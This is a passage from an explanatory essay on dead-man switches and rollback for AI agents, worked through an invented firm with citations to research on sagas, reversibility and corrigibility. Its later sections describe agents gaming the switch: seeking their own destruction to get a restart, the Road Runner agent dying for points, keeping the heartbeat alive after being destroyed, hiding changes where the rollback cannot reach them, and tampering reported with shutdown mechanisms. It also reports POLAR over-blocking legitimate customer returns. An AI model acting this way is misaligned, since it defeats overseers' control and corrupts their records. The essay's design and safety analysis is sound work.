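(10 minutes + 41 seconds) × 200 a minute ≈ 2,140 changes at worst

The switch saves the current state before it rolls anything back, so the changes it undoes can be recovered. But if an employee needed a minute to re-enter each change, an average rollback would take 19 hours to repair, while the agent could redo its own ten minutes of work in ten minutes.

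With a snapshot every minute, the average loss falls to about 240 changes. Even with continuous snapshots, it would be about 137, because people keep working during the 41 seconds before the rollback.

The alternative is to undo only the lost agent's changes. Every entry in the firm's log has a run number, so the switch can find the changes the lost run made since the last confirmed batch and restore the old values. This affects 600 records on average and 1,200 at most. Everyone else's work is kept unless it overlaps with the agent's.

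Such overlaps are rare here. If the sales staff's changes are spread evenly over the customer records, about one rollback in ten will involve a record that someone edited after the agent had converted it. This rises to about one in four if the agent is lost at the very end of a batch. With four losses a year, the firm should expect a conflict about once every two and a half years.

When someone else has since edited data that the agent changed, no automatic way of restoring it is entirely right. Suppose the agent splits a customer's address into separate fields, and a salesperson then corrects the postcode. Restoring the old address erases the correction, while leaving the new one keeps part of the destroyed agent's work. Treating the salesperson's change as something to undo as well would be consistent, but any changes that depended on it would also have to be undone, as would any that depended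 on those.

The firm's switch therefore restores an old value only if the record still contains exactly what the agent wrote. Otherwise it leaves the record alone and lists it for an employee. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply a similar condition before an agent acts. Their program looks for a way to reverse each action, counts some reversals only while the current state still allows them, and blocks the action if it finds none. This improved the agents' scores in only eight of 18 combinations of model and task type, and often lowered the scores of the stronger models. The firm's check runs at the time of the rollback, so it doesn't interfere with the agent's work.

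Other people or programs may also have used the agent's changes without editing the records. If the invoicing program copies a badly converted address onto an invoice, the log shows that the agent changed the address but not that another program read it. Undoing the agent's changes corrects the customer record but leaves the invoice wrong. A snapshot has an advantage here, because restoring the whole server would remove both errors. A transaction would have kept the invoicing program from reading the address until the agent had committed it.

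The firm chooses the log for its automatic rollback. The database writes each log entry in the same transaction as the change, so a crash can't leave a converted record without its old value. The ten-minute snapshots remain as a fallback for a damaged log, or for errors that have spread too far to trace, and an employee has to approve their use. The invoicing program must also ignore records from an unconfirmed batch, which delays some invoices by up to ten minutes but stops it from using changes that the switch might undo.

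## Dealing with effects that no saved state can undo

Restoring a database can't reverse the firm's payments to suppliers. This is an example of what engineers call the *output commit problem*. Rolling back a system doesn't undo its effects on the people and machines outside it, so the designer has to decide what may leave the system before anyone knows whether the work that produced it will be undone.

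Wang and colleagues describe an AI agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent. Restoring the agent's memory would have reversed neither. Restoring saved account settings would have fixed the name, but nothing could have unsent the message.

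In 1985, Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini worked on this problem at IBM for groups of computers that recover from crashes by replaying logged messages. Under the rule in their patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, a message may leave the system only after every earlier message that led to it is in permanent storage. After a crash, the system can replay those earlier messages to return to the state in which it sent the outgoing message.

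*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) classifies message logging as pessimistic, optimistic or causal. Pessimistic logging saves each message before the system acts on it, which slows all the work but lets the system release output immediately. Optimistic logging saves messages in the background, which makes the work faster but delays output until the log catches up.

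The rule is not enough for a dead-man switch that rolls back, because the switch abandons lost work, whereas Strom and Yemini wanted to recreate it. If an agent sends a payment during an unfinished batch and the switch then undoes that batch, the payment remains but the work it belonged to is gone, even if the log is complete. The designer can delay such an effect until the work is confirmed, pair it with a compensating action, or forbid it to any agent that might be lost.

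### Holding an effect until the work is confirmed

*Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes treating each cycle of exploring, acting and checking as one unit, and releasing its effects only after the check succeeds. The firm could do this by having the agent add each payment to a queue, from which a separate program sends the payments once the batch is confirmed. If the agent is lost, the switch deletes the unfinished batch's entries, so none of those payments are sent. The agent also no longer needs access to the bank, so it can't pay anyone after losing contact.

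Payments are delayed by about five minutes on average and ten at most, which hardly matters for an ordinary invoice. The payment program can also fail, so it needs its own heartbeat. The firm has a separate check that triggers after six minutes without a payment. Because the bank would now receive payments in groups every ten minutes, the firm must change this check to count payments entering the queue, or it would trigger during every gap.

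Holding an action back doesn't work when the agent needs its result to continue. An agent booking a trip can't choose hotel dates until the airline confirms the flight. Some payments can't wait either, such as one to a driver who won't unload until the money arrives. If one in five of the firm's payments is this urgent, the payment program sends those immediately, and a batch has one $2,000 payment at risk instead of five totaling $10,000.

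Sometimes the outside service can keep the effect pending instead. A hotel that blocks a deposit on a guest's card, for example, has to collect it within a certain time or the block lapses. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) argues that services for AI agents should generally offer something similar. They would accept an identifier for the agent's task, pass it to any other services they call, and be able to reverse everything done under it. The paper leaves open whether unconfirmed changes should be cancelled automatically after a set time, and how to do this without cutting off long tasks that are going well. Automatic cancellation would put a dead-man switch inside the service, with the usual difficulty of choosing a timeout.

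### Sagas: undoing a chain of actions

If an effect can't be delayed, the next option is to compensate for it afterwards. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem worked out a way to organise this in 1987, called the *saga*. As *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) summarises it, a saga splits a long job into small transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which commits immediately and has a compensating transaction, C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. If Tⱼ fails, the system runs Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁ to offset the completed steps in reverse order.

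Suppose the firm's agent orders goods for $2,000 as a saga:

1. T₁ reserves $2,000 in the purchasing budget.
2. T₂ pays the supplier a $500 deposit.
3. T₃ tries to book a delivery lorry, but none is available.
4. C₂ asks the supplier to return the deposit.
5. C₁ releases the $2,000 reservation.

T₃ needs no compensation because it never committed. But if the agent disappears during step 3, the program running the saga has to check with the lorry company first, just as a database client has to check after a lost confirmation.

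A saga doesn't lock anything for the length of the job, so other people can act on its intermediate results. Another department might cancel a purchase because the budget looked spent, and the compensating action C₁ won't restore that purchase. Compensation generally reaches a state that people can accept, but rarely the original one. The supplier may keep part of the deposit, for example, so Chang and Geng are optimistic when they describe a failed saga as returning to its original state.

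A compensation can fail too. If the supplier doesn't respond to C₂, the saga is neither finished nor undone. The program can try again if the supplier can recognise a repeated request and won't return the deposit twice, which usually requires a fixed reference number. Wang and colleagues warn that a language model generates each request afresh, so a retry may differ from the original and the service may not recognise it as a repeat. An ordinary program, rather than the model, should therefore send the compensations.

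If retrying doesn't help, the program can try an alternative, such as a credit against the next invoice, or pass the problem to an employee. In the meantime, it can run any compensation that doesn't depend on the failed one. Here it could release $1,500 of the budget and keep $500 reserved until the deposit comes back. Completing the job, for example by hiring a different lorry, may also be easier than undoing it.

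Longer sagas are more likely to need human intervention because more compensations have to succeed. If each compensation independently succeeds 95% of the time, all ten in a ten-step saga succeed only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

### Recording the compensation before the agent acts

Much of the work on compensation assumes that the agent still exists. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), for example, describes agents that recover from an error by retrying and compensating. A destroyed agent can't do either, so the compensation has to be recorded outside the agent before the action takes place.

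For an urgent payment, the payment program first records the amount, the supplier, its own reference number and how to request a refund. It then pays and marks the entry as done. If a crash interrupts this sequence, the entry remains unmarked, and the switch can use the reference number to check with the bank, in one query, whether the money left. If the program paid before writing the entry, a crash between the two steps could leave the payment out of the firm's records, which could cost the firm $2,000.

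Something other than the agent must also have the authority to carry out the compensation, because the switch has revoked the agent's credentials by the time the refund is due. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) suggests writing compensation into the policy, so that a rule allowing an action also allows its reversal. For a dead-man switch, that permission must belong to the switch or the payment program. According to the same paper, compensation is hard when several agents work at once, because reversing one agent's actions may disturb another's.

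SagaLLM applies sagas to groups of agents that plan together. It records each operation's inputs, results, inverse and dependencies so that it can work out what to compensate and in what order. Chang and Geng tested it on planning problems such as a Thanksgiving dinner and a wedding disrupted by traffic, and they report that its plans were more consistent than those of language models alone. But these tests are weak evidence that it could get a refund from a real supplier. According to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, SagaLLM also can't recover agents that run ordinary program code, which the firm's agent probably does.

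*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what a dead-man switch needs. It places a proxy, a program that intercepts requests, between the agent and outside services. The proxy rewrites each request into a form it can reverse and rejects any it can't rewrite this way. For a database, it saves the old rows, makes the change and records which rows were affected, all in one transaction. A rollback undoes the changes in reverse order and then restores the agent's files and processes. A user or an outside program can start the rollback, so it doesn't depend on the agent surviving.

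The proxy adds a compensation to its undo log only after the request succeeds, so a crash between the two steps could leave a change that the log doesn't list, although the old rows would still be in the database. Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else is changing the data the agent works on, but that isn't true of the firm's customer records.

The prototype can compensate only database commands. On 50 database tasks, Guo and colleagues replayed recorded requests and took a snapshot after each one, which added 3% to the completion time. They don't report how often recovery succeeded. Their most striking result, a score 15 times higher in a Mario game, comes from rolling back the game, which has no outside effects to reverse.

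Work on reversing an agent's outside effects is still rare. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. They counted 127 that cover updating stored information, 88 that cover auditing it, 66 that cover forgetting it and only 27 (6%) that offer any kind of rollback. Those 27 include systems that only revert the agent's own memory or undo a half-finished workflow. They call the reversal of outside effects "rarer still" but don't count it separately. Their survey isn't exhaustive, and it centres on agent memory, so it may miss older work on databases.

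### Grading actions by how well they can be undone

To decide which actions to hold, compensate or forbid, the designer needs to know which ones can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing outside | Act |
| R1 | Exactly restorable | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
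| R3 | Recoverable only with a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Never act alone |

An action belongs in R1 only if the earlier state is fully recorded, the agent already has the authority to restore it, and nobody outside has seen or used the change. With a dead-man switch, the switch itself must have that authority. An edit that only the agent has permission to reverse may move from R1 to R3 when the agent is destroyed.

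Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that AI agents can call. They judged that 333 change nothing, and rated 115 of the other 203, or 57%, as irreversible (R4). They drafted these labels with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, also with AI assistance, his rating matched the draft for only 75 and was more severe for 67. The 57% figure is therefore a rough guess.

Their experiments with real undo commands are more convincing. In Git, the documented way to undo an agent's commit is to step back one commit. If a colleague had committed in the meantime, this removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place. In a SQLite database, deleting a table the agent had created also erased a row that someone had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a test that only compared it with the earlier state would have passed.

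Whether an action can be undone can also depend on the software. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing unsaved text in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the text in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. A label such as "closing a tab is reversible" would therefore be correct only on some computers.

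Kang and colleagues grade actions on a scale instead. Their program POLAR, which blocks actions it can't find a way to reverse, gives each reversing step a score from 0 to 1. An exact reversal scores w, the confidence that a human expert has assigned to it. A compensation scores

w × (1 − loss)

where the loss reflects costs such as a cancellation fee. With a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.81. An irreversible step scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks the action if that is below 0.80.

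Giving a sequence the score of its weakest step prevents several harmless actions from masking one irreversible action, but it ignores the length of the sequence. Ten steps that each score 0.81 also score 0.81 together. If these scores were independent chances of success, which Kang and colleagues don't claim, the whole sequence would succeed only 12% of the time.

The tests also show that forbidding actions can make agents perform worse. POLAR often blocked agents from processing returns of delivered goods, which customers may have every right to request. On retail tasks, the average score of one model, GPT-OSS-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. On airline tasks, a small model gained 0.080 with POLAR, but it gained 0.087 with a version that had almost no way to find a reversal and so blocked nearly every change. The gain may therefore come mostly from blocking in general rather than from the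 grading. POLAR never carried out the reversals it found, so the experiments don't show whether they would have worked.

Asking for approval is milder than forbidding an action, but it takes up people's time. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded runs without an attack and found that the rules would have stopped the agent for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. A simpler rule that asked before every change would have stopped it 1,895 times. In the 29 runs where they could link a successful attack to a particular action, their rules would have flagged all 29 actions, and the simpler rule would have flagged 18. All 11 extra catches came from treating retrieving a web page as a possible leak, so they provide little evidence about the value of grading reversibility.

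### Robots that learn the way back

Physical environments rarely have restore points. If a robot knocks an object off a table, someone has to pick the object up. This is also a nuisance in *reinforcement learning*, where a robot learns by repeating a task and receiving rewards.

In *Leave no Trace* (2017), Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues trained two policies, or learned ways of behaving, side by side. A forward policy learned the task, and a reset policy learned to return to the starting position. Before each forward action, the reset policy estimated how well it could recover afterwards, which in the simplest case is the probability of getting back. If the estimate fell below a threshold, the reset policy took over and the action didn't happen. A person had to step in only if the reset policy failed repeatedly.

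All the experiments were simulations. In a simple grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78%, and the task took no longer to solve. An arm that pushed a puck needed half as many manual resets as with ordinary training, although it learned somewhat more slowly. A runner on a cliff needed about a tenth as many and ended up performing better, because it spent less time stuck at the bottom.

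Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until the robot has been in that state or a similar one. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, though a broken wine glass is worse than a misplaced block.

Kang and colleagues cite two successors from 2021. Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a system to judge which of two events normally comes first. They reasoned that an action is probably irreversible if its effects never occur in the opposite order. Thananjeyan and colleagues taught a robot about dangerous states from examples collected in advance, so that it had less need to discover them by accident. When the estimated risk rose, a separate recovery policy took control. The reversibility classes and POLAR apply a similar idea to software, but use rules written by people instead of learned estimates.

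The reset policy runs on the robot, so a dead-man switch can't use it once the robot is destroyed. The early stop is still useful if the designer changes what it estimates. Before each movement, the robot would have to check whether the switch could make the scene safe if the robot failed immediately afterwards. Even if a robot arm could put down a heavy load held over a walkway, it shouldn't lift the load there unless its brakes would hold without power.

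### The firm's decision

The firm lists ten things its agent could do with its current access and sorts them by what would remain after a perfect rollback, one that restored every record and file exactly and took every available compensating action.

| Action | Class | What remains after a perfect rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Convert a customer record | Erasable | Nothing, if nobody has used the new version |
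| Merge two duplicate records | Erasable | Nothing, if nobody has used the merged record |
| Save a working file | Erasable | Nothing |
| Add a payment to the queue | Erasable | A short delay in paying |
| Send an urgent payment | Compensable | Bank fees, and a refund that may be late |
| Order goods | Compensable | A cancellation fee |
| Suspend a customer's account | Compensable | Orders the customer couldn't place meanwhile |
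| Email a customer | Final | A message that the customer may have read |
| Send customer details to the wrong company | Final | The company's knowledge of them |
| Delete the only copy of a contract | Final | A missing contract |

An action can change class over time. A queued payment becomes compensable when the payment program sends it, and becomes final if the supplier then goes bankrupt.

The firm holds emails for ten minutes, as it does ordinary payments, since few customers will notice the delay. Before sending an urgent payment, placing an order or suspending an account, the payment program or a similar one records a compensating action. The agent may no longer send customer details outside the firm or permanently delete anything, so an employee has to do both.

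With four losses a year, on average halfway through a batch, the agent would previously have left about ten payments a year, worth $20,000, to sort out. Now the agent can send only urgent payments before the batch is confirmed, so the number falls to about two a year, worth $4,000.

Most of those payments won't need a refund. A correct payment is still correct after the agent is lost, and reversing it would leave a supplier unpaid for goods already delivered. A saga treats the job as all or nothing, so it would compensate the payment anyway. The firm instead has an employee compare each payment with its invoice and request a refund only if they don't match.

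## How the switch changes what an agent has reason to do

A dead-man switch changes what happens after an agent is destroyed, which can change how the agent behaves beforehand. Some agents can foresee what the switch will do and plan around it. Training that keeps whatever scores best can produce the same behaviour in agents that never plan.

### A filter that lets faulty sensors through

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user can also set the chance of a reset for each outcome. If heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, the user will see a coin toss land tails 99% of the time. The device only discards futures, without planning or understanding anything.

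In the story, a user in a wheelchair wants to get their elderly mother out of a burning building, so they set the device to make a reset less likely the farther she is from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The device has a regret button that makes a reset almost certain, but a burning beam kills the user before they can press it.

The button itself makes that death more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that the mother ends up far from the building in 1,000 futures. In 900 of them the user is horrified and presses the button, in 90 the user is content, and in 10 the user dies before they can press it. The button discards the 900, leaving 100, so the user's chance of dying rises from 1% to 10% even though nothing aimed the beam at them.

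The obvious repair is a dead-man switch, such as a wrist sensor that causes a reset if the user's pulse stops. Yudkowsky's essay doesn't consider this repair, so what follows extends its example. If the sensor detects nine of the ten deaths, the user's chance of dying falls to about 1% (1 ÷ 91). That is a large improvement, but the sensor reads "alive" in every death that remains. The filter would also let through futures in which the user is alive but unconscious.

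The repair helps less when good futures are rare. If only one future in 1,000 would satisfy the user, the same sensor leaves that future and one in which the user's death goes undetected, so the user has a 50% chance of dying. The device also breaks down if the chosen outcome is too unlikely, so a strict enough filter selects futures in which the switch is broken.

A stricter repair would reset time unless the user typed a long password, much as a router restores its old settings unless the engineer confirms the new ones. This would exclude most futures in which the user is dead or unconscious, but not those in which someone forces the user to type. Yudkowsky concludes that a wish is safe only if the device shares all of the user's standards of judgment. In a note added in 2024, he stresses that the device isn't an AI.

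Real engineers can't reset time, but any process that repeatedly discards failures filters in a similar way. If the firm in the invented example tests many versions of its agent and keeps those that trigger the switch least often, it will keep the reliable versions, but also any whose failures the detector misses.

### When an agent gains from its own destruction

Suppose that an agent's destruction causes a rollback, after which a replacement pursues the same goal. Let R be the value of starting again from the restore point, D the cost of destruction and V the value of going on from the current state, all measured by the agent's goal. The agent gains from its own destruction when

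R − D > V

If the state restored by a rollback is worth 10 to the agent and being destroyed subtracts 1, destruction is worth 9. An agent whose current state is worth 4 therefore gains 5 by being destroyed, while one whose current state is worth 12 loses 3. This gives the agent a reason to seek its own destruction when its work has gone badly since the restore point.

This assumes that the agent's goal counts what the replacement achieves. For an agent that values only the results of its own run, R is zero. The calculation also assumes that the switch works. If it triggers with probability p, and a missed trigger leaves nothing of value, the condition becomes

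pR − D > V

With the same figures (10, 1 and 4), the agent gains only if the switch works more than half the time.

A rollback can also encourage an agent to take risks. Suppose a careful plan is worth 10, and a reckless one is worth either 14 or 0 with equal probability. The reckless plan averages 7, so the careful one is better. But suppose the agent can destroy itself after a bad result to trigger a rollback, and each destruction subtracts 1 from the final value. It can then use the careful plan, so a bad result is worth 9 instead of 0, and the reckless plan averages 11.5. With unlimited attempts, the reckless plan is worth 13, because the agent eventually gets the 14 and destroys itself once on average. People who play a video game from a saved position take risks for the same reason. In the firm, however, each attempt could leave payments and emails that no rollback can undo, and the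 agent's goal might not count them.

### Death in a mathematical model

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a simpler case, in which nothing follows the agent's death. They studied AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that no computer could run exactly, and some closely related agents. At each step the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward. Death means no further observation arrives. The agent's model of the world can represent the chance of death by giving all possible next observations probabilities that add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.95, the chance of death is 0.05.

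Martin and colleagues proved that, for an agent that maximises reward, death is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of zero. An agent that knows its environment will therefore avoid certain death if its rewards range from 0 to 1, but seek it if all its rewards are negative. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change behaviour, because it lowers the value of every option equally, but here it can, because the value of death stays at zero.

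When R and D are both zero, the earlier condition means that the agent gains from death only if V is negative. With a rollback, it gains if V is less than R − D. An agent with positive rewards would avoid an ordinary death but may gain from one that leads to a restart. An agent with negative rewards may lose its reason to die if it expects its replacement to keep receiving them.

That second possibility matters because Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest negative rewards as a safeguard. They reason that an agent capable enough to destroy itself would do so before it became more dangerous, though they concede that a suicidal agent is itself a risk. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) similarly propose agents whose only final goal is to be shut down, and argue that they can answer the objection that such agents would manipulate people into shutting them down. Under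 either proposal, a switch that automatically started a replacement could defeat the safeguard.

An agent also can't learn from its own death. Suppose it initially gives equal odds to a safe world and one with a 10% chance of death at every step. After surviving ten steps, it will put the probability of the dangerous world at 26%, and after 50 steps at 0.5%, even if it lives there. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying approaches zero along the path it actually takes, though it may still expect to die if it did something else, such as jump off a cliff. An agent restored from saved memory has a similar problem, because the memory predates the loss. It will underestimate the danger unless it receives a record of past losses from outside the restore point.

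### A game-playing agent that profited from dying

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player is a bird that collects seed and runs from a coyote. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a known problem with agents that learn this game by trial and error. They learn to lose a life at a precise moment so that they repeat part of Level 1, where they score more than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

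In the condition, R is what the agent can score by repeating Level 1, D is what it gives up by losing a life, and V is the little it can score on Level 2. The game strengthens the incentive to lose a life because it sends the bird back without taking away its points, so the agent can earn points for the same stretch of road twice.

Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent all deaths on Level 1. A person watched the agent for about four and a half hours and blocked dangerous moves, and a program trained on those decisions then took over. Deaths were rare at first. But after 16 million frames, the agent found another way to gain reward by dying: it moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the coyote. The program failed to block this, presumably because the position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised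 agent. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training data, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

The agent didn't need to understand the blocking program. Random exploration eventually produced a death that the program didn't recognise, and the points reinforced it. The Outcome Pump involves the same kind of selection, but with a time machine instead of a training process.

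Saunders and colleagues also trained agents by penalising each death instead of blocking the actions that led to it. The penalty was larger than the total reward an agent could earn in a whole game, so dying was never worthwhile. These agents died far less often than unsupervised ones, but the rate didn't appear to be falling to zero. A separate test with the game Pong may explain why. As the agent continued to learn, it forgot how bad the forbidden move was and had to repeat it to relearn the penalty. Removing the incentive for a behaviour may therefore not be enough to stop it.

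### Making the agent indifferent

Another drawback of a fixed penalty is that raising it enough to deter destruction can give an agent a much stronger reason to interfere with the switch. In the earlier example, D would have to exceed 10 to make destruction unprofitable in every state worth zero or more. If D rises from 1 to 11, an agent whose current state is worth 12 loses 13 instead of 3 when the switch triggers.

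The alternative is to adjust the payoff so that destruction is always worth exactly as much as going on:

compensation = V − (R − D)

The compensation is −5 when V is 4, a deduction that cancels the gain, and 3 when V is 12, a bonus that cancels the loss.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed modifying an AI's goal so that it values its own destruction exactly as much as success. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it is turning against people. The AI would normally have a reason to seize the detonator first, but with this correction, seizing it would only complicate the AI's plan. The designers would need to be able to modify the AI's goal, but not to understand it. Armstrong preferred to tie the correction to an event whose probability stays fixed, such as a quantum measurement, whereas a dead-man switch depends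 on the agent's survival, which the agent can easily influence.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues studied an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted the agent to shut down when someone presses the button, neither prevent nor cause a press, build only helpers that also obey the button, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. They proved that too low a payoff for shutting down gives the agent a reason to stop people from pressing the button, for example by deceiving them. Too high a payoff gives it a reason to get the button pressed. If it can't reach the button, it might deliberately do harm so that the programmers press it.

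Exact compensation removes both reasons, in the sense that the agent won't sacrifice anything to change the probability of a press. But Soares and colleagues found two serious objections to it.

An agent that is compensated for whatever it loses in a shutdown has no reason to keep the shutdown system working. In one example, the agent writes software to control heavy machinery. If making the machinery obey the shutdown button takes even slight effort, the agent won't do it, because the compensation covers whatever is lost after a press. Similarly, an agent indifferent to a dead-man switch would spend no effort on keeping its heartbeat accurate or its work recoverable, so the designer would have to secure both without the agent's help.

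The other objection is that the agent can gain by "managing the news". Suppose it receives 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, for an average of 5. It could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would stay unpressed only after heads, so the unpressed case would be worth 10. Because the compensation makes a press worth as much as the unpressed case, the agent values the arrangement at 10 instead of 5 and builds the arm.

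With a dead-man switch, compensation meant to remove one reason for self-destruction would create another, because the agent could benefit from a mechanism that destroys it whenever its work turns out badly. Arbital's online reference article *Utility indifference* describes a related design in which the agent always acts as if the chance of a button press were 25%. Such an agent could buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and behave as if it had a 75% chance of winning. The article compares this use of the button to an outcome pump.

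Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- *Causal indifference* ignores whatever the button's state reveals about the coin. According to Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, it also gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown and avoid building disobedient helpers, but no reason to keep people properly informed. Arbital suspects that ignoring real connections between the button and other events could also lead the agent to misjudge the world.
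- A payoff can depend on an event outside the agent's influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, imagine a robot that gives concertgoers wristbands showing they are over 18 and later earns rewards for serving drinks to anyone who wears one. It gives everybody a wristband. If its reward depended on who would have received a wristband had it checked every identity card, it would gain nothing from this. But such a payoff follows an imagined course of events, so it is unsuitable where people need the real event to control the agent.
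- A slightly imperfect correction may last longer. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent with an exact correction would lose nothing by deleting it, and suggest a small deviation to give the agent a reason to keep it.

Researchers still disagree about how far such repairs can go. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions across a certain class of environments. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) nevertheless presents a method meant to meet four of the conditions for any goal, with an extension meant to meet the fifth, which concerns helpers. The two results may be compatible, since the proof covers environments in which the agent can rewrite its own rewards. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes stable indifference as an unsolved design problem.

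*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) avoids compensation altogether. Its agent is unsure what people want, so it has a reason to leave its off switch working, because a person's decision to press the switch is evidence that continuing would be a mistake. This argument is much weaker for a dead-man switch, since a timeout can expire because a program crashed or someone unplugged a cable, which is no evidence that the agent was doing anything wrong.

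### Protecting the heartbeat and hiding changes

An agent whose work is going well has reason to keep the switch from triggering. If the current state is worth 12 to the agent and destruction is worth 9, it would give up anything worth less than 3 to prevent a trigger that was otherwise certain. It could do this by avoiding crashes, which is welcome, or by disabling the switch, for example by starting a separate program that keeps sending the heartbeat after the agent is destroyed.

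*ShutdownMod* (2026) cites research in which some AI models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. A dead-man switch that rolls back the environment could give an agent a stronger incentive to tamper than a plain shutdown would, because it can also undo work the agent has already done.

How an agent learns can affect whether it acquires this incentive. Arbital summarises work by Orseau and Armstrong on two standard methods. Q-learning rates a situation by the best action available next, so an occasional interruption doesn't lower the rating. Sarsa rates it by what actually happened next, so an agent may learn to avoid situations where people tend to interrupt it. A small change to Sarsa fixes this. But these results concern temporary interruptions of agents that can't modify themselves, so they are only a partial guide to switches that respond to destruction.

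An agent can also leave the switch alone and put its changes where the rollback can't reach them. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a similar problem with a simple form of compensation, which makes the agent indifferent to shutdown only once it reaches a state where the shutdown button exists. The agent may still have a reason to avoid such states, or to turn itself into an agent without a button. Similarly, the firm's agent could copy its results to a server that the log doesn't cover.

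The agent could also use the firm's rule for conflicts by persuading a salesperson to make a trivial edit to each record. The switch would then leave those records alone and list them for an employee. Such conflicts are normally rare, so a list of several dozen after the loss of a single agent would be a warning sign.

Confirming the work in batches reduces the incentive to interfere, because an agent near the end of the job has less than a hundredth as much to protect as it would without batches. However, it also gives the agent a reason to confirm bad work early, because the automatic rollback cannot undo confirmed work.

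### The firm's decision

The firm uses whichever version of its agent has the highest rating. The rating could favour versions that crash when a batch has gone badly, even if none of them plans to. Suppose each correct record in a confirmed batch adds one point and each wrong one subtracts ten. A version that has spoiled 150 of a batch's 1,200 records would score −450 by confirming it (1,050 − 1,500). If it crashed instead, the switch would undo the batch, and a replacement that made no mistakes would score 1,200.

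The firm therefore lets the agent ask for a rollback of its current batch. The agent loses 20 points for a request and 100 for a lost run. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) offers some support for this, because it drops the usual requirement that an agent never cause a request to shut it down. Encouraging a shutdown may be the right choice if the agent would otherwise cause a catastrophe.

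The firm also decides that mistakes in an undone batch still count against the rating, while correct records in it earn nothing. Withholding credit for the correct records prevents the agent from earning points for them twice, as the Road Runner agent could.

| Response to the spoiled batch | Rating if undone mistakes are free | Rating if undone mistakes count |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm it | −450 | −450 |
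| Crash, and a replacement redoes it | 1,100 | −400 |
| Ask for a rollback and redo it | 1,180 | −320 |

Asking for a rollback scores 80 points more than crashing in either column. Counting undone mistakes doesn't affect that choice, because the agent has already made them, but it affects how carefully the agent works beforehand. If undone mistakes didn't count, a spoiled batch would score only 20 points less than a perfect one, so a version could come out ahead by working fast and carelessly and asking for many rollbacks.

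These ratings would also reward an agent for hiding its mistakes, so the firm no longer lets the agent confirm its own work. A separate program checks 60 randomly chosen records in each batch and confirms the batch only if all 60 are correct. A batch with 150 wrong records would have less than a 1 in 3,000 chance of passing. A batch with 12 wrong records would pass more than half the time, so the firm still needs to keep the log for the whole job.

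## Attacks on the switch and through it

Anyone who can fake or hide the loss of an agent can control a dead-man switch. The timeouts calculated earlier assume accidental failures, but an attacker can choose when to strike and cut two network routes at once. The estimate that both routes would fail together once in 1,800 years therefore doesn't apply to sabotage.

| Part attacked | What the attacker does | What the attacker gains | Main defence |
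|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | Blocks it | A halt or rollback at a chosen moment | Separate channels and a limit on automatic rollbacks |
| Heartbeat | Forges or replays it | Time to act after the agent is gone | Fresh signed heartbeats and a detector the agent can't write to |
| Restore point | Alters or deletes it | A bad state that the switch itself puts in force | Protected restore points, including old ones |
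| Restore | Provokes one | A second payment, or a second use of an approval | Records that the rollback doesn't touch |

### Blocking the heartbeat

Blocking is the easiest attack because the attacker doesn't need to know what the heartbeat contains. They can jam a radio link, flood the detector with traffic or crash the agent.

In the invented example, the switch triggers after 30 seconds of silence, and a batch takes ten minutes. An attacker can therefore prevent the firm from ever confirming a batch by blocking the heartbeat for 30 seconds near the end of each one, or 5% of the time.

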